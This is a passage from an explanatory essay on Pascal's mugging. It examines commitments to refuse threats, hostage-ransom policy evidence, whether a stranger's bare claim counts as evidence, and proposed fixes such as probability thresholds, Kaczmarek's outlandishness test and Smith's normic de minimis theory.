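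A sender can make commitments too. An extortionist might arrange for the window to break automatically unless the money arrives. If the shopkeeper learns of this before adopting a policy, paying is better. If the extortionist first learns that the shopkeeper never pays, he has no reason to make the arrangement. The argument for refusing therefore holds only if the receiver commits first or the sender expects the commitment.

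### Offers

Bostrom's mugger also begins with a threat, but he has forgotten his gun. He then makes what he calls a "business proposition", and the LessWrong post points out that a policy of refusing blackmail does not cover it. If the mugger is telling the truth, both he and Pascal gain. Pascal can't refuse every beneficial offer without giving up ordinary trade.

He could pay only on delivery. An honest magician could perform the magic first and collect the wallet afterward, while a fraud would get nothing. But this rule would lose the offers of any honest magicians who insisted on payment in advance. Paying at once is worth 100 − 1, or 99 happy days on average. Paying on delivery is worth about 100 days multiplied by the share of honest magicians who would accept it, so the rule is better only if that share exceeds 99 percent. If the mugger promises 1,000 times as much, the share has to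 exceed 99.999 percent. For a receiver with unbounded value, this rule also fails if the promise is large enough.

Commenters under the post looked for a rule that a larger promise could not defeat. One proposed that, for any state of knowledge, there should be a limit on the probability of any event multiplied by its value. Another replied that the mugger's words are part of what the receiver knows, so naming a larger number could raise the limit. To prevent this, the same limit would have to cover all claims that differ only in the number, so that the mugger could get past it only with better evidence. Someone else asked how high the limit should be. If it is worth 20 happy years, muggers can take nearly everything the receiver has, and if it is lower, the receiver may see no point in saving for retirement.

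Before he hears the final offer, Pascal fixes the wrong thing, a single credence that the mugger will keep any promise, however generous. A commenter pointed out that if the mugger had then promised only an easy card trick, Pascal should have thought him quite likely to deliver. A credence in "any promise" averages over promises of very different sizes, so Pascal should revise it when he learns which one he has been offered. The mugger's defenders answered that all the large promises depend on the same magic, so a credence in the magic covers them all.

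### Being known to pay

Bostrom's mugger picks Pascal because he has heard that Pascal always maximizes expected value and counts happy days without limit, and he makes the magical offer only after Pascal confirms this. A commenter under the 2010 post warned that once Pascal has paid, anyone can use the same story to take his money as often as they like. Another calculated that someone who owned all the money in the world and paid $10 for each one-in-a-quadrillion chance of the reward would have a 94 percent chance of running out before winning.

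A participant in a related LessWrong discussion remarked that being visibly vulnerable to such muggings may guarantee that they occur, so they stop being evidence. Suppose a real magician would approach Pascal tonight whatever his reputation, while frauds approach a known payer every night but a known refuser only one night in 1,000. If Pascal is a known payer, he will hear the claim tonight whether or not there is a real magician, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If he is a known refuser, the ratio is 1,000.

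Refusing therefore makes the claims that still arrive more believable, just as giving reports a weight of 0.59 leads to reports that should get a weight of 0.74. In both cases the receiver has to keep giving the claims less weight than their reliability warrants. If the receiver is known to pay, the claim doesn't change his credence, as with babbling, so if his credence was already above zero, a large enough promise could still persuade him to pay.

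In the 1980s, militants in Lebanon were holding Western hostages, and churches were trying to free them. Con men claimed to be in touch with the kidnappers, and two of them got a down payment from the Church of England. This account comes from the foreword to *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins 2018), a paper from the research organization RAND.

The danger of repeated muggings doesn't by itself justify refusing. Suppose losing $5 is worth −5 units, and losing every dollar a person will ever earn is worth −5,000,000. If the person gives the mugger's promise a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, any promised benefit above 5 × 10²² units has an expected value that outweighs the loss of all those earnings. A philosopher who defends fanaticism made this point in an online discussion of that defense. Fanaticism is the view that for any probability above zero, some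 prize is large enough to make a gamble on it better than a modest certain good.

The same philosopher still thinks that people who accept fanaticism can probably refuse the mugger. The philosopher suggests that a mugging differs from many other long shots because it involves another agent acting strategically to get something. Suppose a donor can either prevent one death from malaria or fund research that has a tiny chance of making endless happy lives possible in the distant future. The donor's willingness to fund the research won't change the physics that determines whether it can succeed. A richer decision rule might treat muggings and cases like this one differently, but the philosopher called this speculation and had no concrete proposal.

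The distinction is useful, but some charitable long shots are still open to manipulation. The physics may not depend on how the donor responds, but the fundraiser who estimates the number of future lives has an interest in that response. If donors are known to respond to large estimates, they will hear more of them, so a donor may need to decide in advance how to treat the fundraiser's figures, even when the underlying gamble is natural.

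### Whether a refusal holds

The United States has long had a policy of refusing concessions to terrorists who take hostages, reasoning that they will not kidnap Americans if they get nothing for it. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism and game theory*, note that this implicitly assumes that terrorists gain only from having their demands met and that both sides are fully informed. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, had already asked when a government would want to commit itself to such a policy.

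RAND researchers who studied hostage cases in the early 1970s found little correlation between a government's negotiating policy and whether further kidnappings followed. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* finds no clear evidence that the US refusal to pay ransoms makes terrorists target Americans less often, and strong evidence that it puts hostages at greater risk once they are taken. Other statistical work concludes that ransoms encourage more kidnappings. The evidence is hard to interpret because governments that refuse and governments that pay differ in many other ways. But if refusing makes each case worse, as New America finds, it has to prevent a good many kidnappings to be worthwhile.

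Jenkins gives three reasons why the policy may fail to deter kidnappers: they may not know about it, may not believe it, or may not care. Mixed signals partly explain the first two. American families routinely pay ransoms in domestic kidnappings, often with help from the FBI, and the policy never barred private payments abroad. Even after rescues, terrorists elsewhere chose to believe that the rescue story was covering up a payment.

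The government also broke its own rule in the 1980s, when it secretly sold arms to Iran so that Iran would use its influence to free hostages in Lebanon. A commitment is hardest to keep when the claim looks true and the victims are identifiable people with families. Like a limit on how often a source may raise the alarm, a commitment works only if the receiver will sometimes reject a claim that is probably genuine.

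A policy of never paying can fail to deter threats even if exceptions are rare. Suppose an extortionist loses 2 units in effort and risk by making a threat and gains 30 if the receiver pays. He will make the threat whenever the chance of payment is above one in 15. An exception for the very worst threats is even more dangerous when threats take no effort or risk, because senders will make those threats. If a receiver announces that he never pays muggers unless at least a googolplex lives are at stake, they will claim that at least that many are.

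A policy of never paying doesn't deter senders who want something other than payment. Some terrorists take hostages for publicity, or as shields against attack. Others make demands they know the government will refuse, so that they can kill the hostages and blame the government. A being that threatened 3↑↑↑↑3 lives for five dollars might also have another aim, such as seeing what the receiver would do.

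The consequences kidnappers face afterward appear to matter most. According to Jenkins, kidnappings decline where the authorities catch the kidnappers, punish them severely and destroy their groups. This works whether or not the kidnappers want money, and it doesn't require anyone to refuse a ransom while a hostage's life depends on it.

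## Whether a bare claim should count as evidence

Receivers need to know whether a mugger's words are evidence if they decide case by case, but not if they have committed in advance to refusing muggers. Philosophers have disagreed about whether such words are evidence since Yudkowsky posed the puzzle. A claim is bare if its only support is that somebody made it.

### Why opposite possibilities rarely balance

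A claim is no evidence only if its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. For the mugger's claim to have that ratio, beings who can save 3↑↑↑↑3 lives would have to make it exactly as often as people who can't. Those two frequencies depend on unrelated facts, such as how beings outside our universe behave and how common frauds are, so an exact match would be a remarkable coincidence.

Some commenters on Yudkowsky's 2007 post thought that the possibilities of causing and preventing harm cancel out. One pointed out that typing QWERTYUIOP might cause vast suffering through some quirk of a simulation, but nobody avoids typing it, because nothing connects those letters with causing suffering rather than preventing it. Yudkowsky replied, as he did about the threat, that a program calculating both probabilities would have no reason to find them equal.

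*Pascal's Muggle* adds a second reason. Suppose that, before the mugger says anything, paying him is exactly as likely to save 3↑↑↑3 people as to kill them. His claim that he will save them breaks the tie, because a being who means to save people and one who means to kill them are not equally likely to make it. If each possibility has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and the claim favors saving by one part in a million, the two probabilities differ by 10⁻²⁶. With 10³⁰ lives at stake, paying would save 10,000 lives on average.

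This argument is sound, but it shows only that a claim almost always changes credence, not in which direction. Bostrom's mugger assumes that his assertion must count a little in his favor, but the likelihood ratio could be below 1, in which case the assertion would count against him.

Yudkowsky also allows that the probabilities could balance if some mathematical requirement forced them to. Strategic behavior can create such a requirement in a babbling equilibrium, where messages carry no information. But even one sender in a trillion who speaks without calculating the effect is enough to upset the balance.

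The problem also arises when nobody makes a claim. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger warns Pascal's descendant that driving to one shop takes him past a diplomatic building, where he might collide with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. The descendant invents an equally strange danger for the other shop, whose bright orange packaging might make some future politician irritable. He proposes treating the two risks as equal, since nobody could work out which is greater. The mugger answers that having a story about each shop does not make the stories equally plausible, and that the smallest difference is enough to decide between them.

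The two sides mean different things by "equal". Yudkowsky has in mind a program that can compute each probability to as many digits as it needs, which a person can't do. If the descendant has no more reason to fear one road than the other, he can reasonably say that his credences are equal, even if an exact calculation would give different probabilities.

### Many muggers

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) makes the most developed case for cancelling. It continues Bostrom's dialogue, and Pascal first tries to escape by choosing his credences carefully. He gives the mugger a probability of 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)) of delivering x happy days, so every promise is worth less than a millionth of a day. He also gives a probability of 1/2ˣ to the mugger promising x days. The mugger then announces that whenever he would promise x days, 2ˣ colleagues will silently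 promise the same. Each large value of x now adds nearly a millionth of a day to the total, and since x has no limit, neither does the total. Even if Pascal divides the total by 10¹⁸ because the story about the colleagues is so far-fetched, it remains infinite. He can find a function that falls fast enough to keep the total finite, but he has to admit that he chose it only to keep his wallet.

A stranger then offers Pascal a different reply, modelled on the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager. That objection is that a god who rewards believers is no more probable than one who rewards unbelievers. Similarly, one of the mugger's colleagues might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing, and Pascal thinks this no less likely than the mugger keeping his promise. The two rewards cancel when he compares the expected value of refusing with that of accepting, so he keeps his wallet.

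Hiller and Hasan explain the mugger's success by salience. A possibility is salient when it has entered a person's calculation, even if only as one of a long series that the person hasn't considered individually. The mugger brings in remote possibilities about what happens if Pascal pays, but not the matching ones about what happens if he refuses. Pascal may drop a remote possibility once he notices a matching one with the same probability and value. For example, the wallet might sprout wings and fly into the mugger's sink if the mugger takes it home, or into Pascal's if Pascal keeps it. The paired possibilities need not be this similar.

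A small probability still counts under this rule when no opposite possibility cancels it. The mugger objects that any large danger divides into tiny ones, since he might knock Pascal out at any of countless instants, each with a minute probability. But walking away makes Pascal less likely to be hit at each instant, so nothing cancels these dangers and he has to count them. Hiller and Hasan count the small climate harm from a car journey for the same reason.

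The mugger's best objection is that he has given his word, whereas the generous colleague is idle speculation. The stranger concedes that some of these outcomes may objectively be more likely than others, and that Pascal should perhaps accept if the totals on the two sides differ. But he denies that Pascal has any reason to think they differ.

A bare claim can give Pascal a reason to pay even if it is very weak evidence. Suppose he gives a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ to dealing with a being who will give 10¹⁸ happy days either to people who pay or to people who refuse. If 60 percent of such beings who offer to reward payment do so, and the rest reward refusal, paying is worth 20 more happy days than refusing, and his wallet is worth only one. Paying is better whenever the share is above 50.5 percent, or above 50.0005 percent if the promise is 1,000 times larger and his credence stays the same. Beings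 that say they will do something are surely somewhat more likely to do it than to do the reverse.

Adding more unspoken possibilities doesn't remove this tilt toward paying. If Pascal has no idea whether the others favor paying, they cancel out, and the one difference he does have an opinion about still decides the matter. The many-muggers reply therefore works well against dangers that people merely imagine, where nobody's words favor either side. Against an actual mugger, it also needs an argument that the mugger's conduct does not favor paying.

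### When a claim counts against itself

Hiller and Hasan argue in a footnote that the encounter is evidence against the mugger's powers, because beings with vast powers are much less likely than ordinary people to want Pascal's wallet.

The conclusion depends on treating the claim and the request as one piece of evidence. Suppose a being with real powers would announce them one time in ten, and an ordinary stranger would claim them one time in a million. The announcement alone should multiply the odds that the powers are real by 100,000. Suppose also that only one in a million of the real beings who announce themselves would ask for a wallet, while nearly every fraud would. The request then divides the odds by a million, so the whole encounter reduces them to a tenth of their original value. Slightly different guesses would have raised the odds instead, and nobody has data on how such beings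 behave.

Even if the encounter lowers the odds that the mugger has the powers he claims, that may not help Pascal, because it lowers the chance of a reward for refusing as well as for paying. If Pascal's credence falls from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹⁷ and the remaining possibilities still favor payers by 60 to 40, paying is worth two days more than refusing. The offer would fail at every size only if the credence kept falling as fast as the promise grew, which the outbidding argument also failed to establish. Paying would be harmful only if the beings who ask for wallets punished payment more often than they rewarded it.

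People also say that an extreme claim is evidence against itself when they mean only that a larger claim is less believable than a smaller one. A larger claim is less believable if the sizes liars name have a heavier tail than the sizes of true stakes, or if the prior falls with size, as under the leverage penalty. But larger claims are not less believable under every prior. A comment under *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* imagines that some simple way of simulating people always produces the same number of them. If that number were 7,402,118, a claim of exactly 7,402,118 victims would be more credible than a claim of 7,402,117, because a liar would be unlikely to name the right number by chance.

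### What it costs to ignore small probabilities

A receiver could ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold instead of arguing about the likelihood ratio. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* shows how to exploit a person who does this. Suppose a friend treats any probability of 1/20 or less as zero. You offer him a game with a twenty-sided die in which he wins a penny on 19 faces and loses everything he owns on the other. His rule ignores the chance of losing, so he plays each time, and after 14 rolls he is more likely than not to be ruined. The same game works against a lower threshold if the die has more sides.

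Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2016 against ignoring small probabilities. Kaczmarek argues in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* that people who ignore small enough probabilities will pass up long shots worth taking and will also accept arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) argue that a threshold for ignoring probabilities either is unusable by people with ordinary limits on their time and information, or leads them to ignore things they shouldn't, even a person's certain death. If the death could happen at any of a million moments, for example, the probability of its happening at each one is small.

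Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that refusing long shots also has strange consequences. Suppose a prize ten times as large is always worth a 1 percent reduction in the probability of winning. Someone who starts with one certain happy day and makes 3,666 such trades ends up with a chance of just under 10⁻¹⁶ of winning 10³⁶⁶⁶ days. Anyone who prefers the certain day must either reject at least one trade or have circular preferences. Under a threshold rule, the trade to reject is the one that crosses the threshold, where a 1 percent reduction in the probability makes an enormous prize worthless.

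The philosopher Petra Kosonen has argued that people who discount small probabilities to zero can lose money through a series of trades that each look good to them. Suppose someone who ignores probabilities below 1 percent holds a ticket that is valid only if a coin lands heads, and then has a 1.5 percent chance of winning $1,000,000. Before the toss, the chance of winning is 0.75 percent, so the ticket seems worthless, and the holder pays a dollar to swap it for one that pays $1,000 on heads. If the coin lands heads, the original ticket's chance rises to 1.5 percent and it seems worth $15,000, so the holder pays another dollar to swap back. The holder now has the original ticket and two dollars less.

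Counting every probability also causes problems when value has no upper limit. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?*, a 2025 forum post, cites Wilkinson for the view that avoiding risk-neutral maximizing leads to contradictions, and a 2025 work by Kosonen for the view that risk-neutral maximizing does too. Problems with one policy are therefore not enough reason to adopt the other.

### Leaving out the outlandish

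Kaczmarek proposes ignoring some possibilities for a reason other than their low probability, starting from two offers. In one, a shifty man asks for pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children, and promises to release it for the same pocket change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, yet would refuse the man and accept the warlord's offer, a distinction that a rule about probability can't make.

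Kaczmarek's first attempt allows a receiver to ignore any outcome that is far enough from the receiver's best model of the world. Ten heads in a row is improbable but requires no change to the model. A discovery that invisible goblins pull objects to the ground would leave most everyday beliefs intact, but it would overturn the laws of nature, so it is very far from the model.

This version has a problem when we are unsure which model is true. Suppose a physicist is evenly divided between string theory and a rival theory, and has built a device that will destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if the rival is true. If the disaster's distance is 1 on string theory and 100 on the rival, its average distance is 50.5. It would be mad to switch the device on, even though a disaster at that distance may seem far-fetched enough to ignore. Kaczmarek also constructs a case with three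 models in which averaging the distances leads a receiver to treat an event as certain when only a model with 2 percent credence supports it.

The revised test therefore uses probability again, but applies it to models rather than events. An outcome is outlandish if it happens only in models that together have a tiny share of the receiver's credence. Snow in Los Angeles is rare but not outlandish, because it happens in models that nearly everyone accepts. The spell works only in models that hardly anyone accepts, so a receiver may treat the shifty man's offer as a certain loss of pocket change, however many people he promises to save.

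This rule has advantages over a threshold. Tossing a coin first halves the probability of a prize but doesn't make it any more outlandish, so the trade with the lottery ticket no longer works. Evidence can also restore what the rule leaves out, whereas it could never persuade Yudkowsky's Muggle. Someone who saw the man raise the dead with a spell would have to give more credence to models that include magic, and the man's offers would no longer be negligible.

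The rule still leaves the receiver to decide how small a "tiny share" is, and some true discoveries once fitted only models that hardly anyone believed. The rule also does not exclude the claim of the mugger in the pub, because his story of a secret plague and a brewery that makes vaccines breaks no law of nature. Even after allowing for a 99 percent chance that humanity will die out later anyway, the descendant values buying the pint at a tenth of a life, and he buys it. Kaczmarek replies that ordinary physics at least limits how much such a mugger can credibly promise. Another problem is that if ignoring the outlandish is optional, a receiver could choose the smaller of two equally improbable outlandish prizes by ignoring only the larger one. Kaczmarek notes that this problem goes away if taking outlandish gambles is irrational, but leans toward permitting them.

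Martin Smith reaches a similar view by another route. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, imagines a stranger who threatens to order a nuclear strike unless he gets a wallet. Under expected utility theory, a one-in-a-billion chance of several billion deaths is reason enough to hand it over. Smith first considers ignoring every outcome below a probability threshold, but in a lottery with enough tickets, that would leave no outcomes to calculate with. He instead proposes measuring risk by how abnormal an outcome would be, meaning roughly how much special explanation it would require. A stranger in the street being able to launch a nuclear strike would need such an explanation, unlike any particular ticket's win.

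Kaczmarek's test less clearly excludes the nuclear threat, because the threat involves no magic. Kaczmarek suspects that Smith's account would let people ignore the chance of snow in Los Angeles. Each account seems to handle one of the two cases better.

Abnormality also has a weakness that probability lacks. If every way a machine could fail would need a special explanation, then its failing at all is abnormal too. But a machine with 1,000 parts, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of breaking, will suffer a breakage 63 percent of the time, and its owner should not ignore that risk. Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson have published three objections to Smith's theory. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* responds to them and outlines ways to modify the theory.

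### When only the direction counts

Whether a bare claim counts as evidence matters most to a receiver with strict priorities, such as someone who thinks no amount of money outweighs a life. Smith describes a doctor choosing among three medicines that all cure a fatal disease but may kill the patient, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If a death is infinitely bad, all three medicines are infinitely bad in expectation, and the doctor has no reason to prefer the safest. Scoring lives on a separate scale solves that problem, but even the smallest difference in the risk of death would still outweigh any amount of money.

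A stranger who threatens one death can therefore take everything such a person owns, if paying seems to lower the probability of that death by even 10⁻³⁰. Threatening more deaths would add nothing. A leverage penalty or a low general opinion of strangers gives no protection, because it shrinks the difference in the probability of death between paying and refusing without changing its sign, and such a person decides by the sign alone.

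The size of the threat matters again only when both paying and refusing could affect the higher value. If the money would otherwise pay for a smoke alarm that lowers the chance of a death by one in ten million, the stranger has to threaten more than 10²³ deaths to outweigh that benefit, and the reasons for doubting large numbers apply as before.

A stranger can exploit such a claim without asking for money. In *Pascal's reverse-mugging*, he tells Pascal that he has claimed the apples on a public tree, worth $5, and will create and kill 3↑↑↑3 people if Pascal takes any. A receiver with strict priorities would have to leave the apples alone if the warning made taking them even slightly more dangerous. If a second stranger threatened the same deaths unless Pascal took the apples, Pascal would have to decide which stranger was more credible, even if the difference was only one part in 10³⁰. A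 receiver who treated such threats as evidence against what they claim could still be steered by anyone who demanded the opposite of what they wanted.

An ordinary receiver refuses under any of three verdicts on a bare claim, so the verdicts can look alike. The claim may be no evidence, meaning its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. It may be evidence too weak to act on, meaning it moves the receiver's credence by less than the decision requires. Or it may be evidence that the receiver has ruled out by policy, however strong it is. The table shows how receivers who would otherwise refuse respond to each verdict.

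| Verdict on the claim | Bounded value, low ceiling | Unbounded value | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Weak evidence in favor of complying | Refuses | Complies if the number is large enough | Complies |
| Ruled out by policy | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

For a receiver with strict priorities, no evidence is too weak to act on. To avoid acting on a bare claim, they need either the reasons for and against acting to balance exactly, which an actual speaker's words will nearly always prevent, or a rule that excludes such claims, like Kaczmarek's or Smith's.

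But strict priority also applies to the decision to adopt such a rule. If the rule would let even one more person die on average, the receiver may not adopt it to save money, time or other lesser goods. The rule might save at least as many lives as it loses, though, because people who want somebody dead would soon be giving orders to anyone known to obey every stranger who mentions a death.
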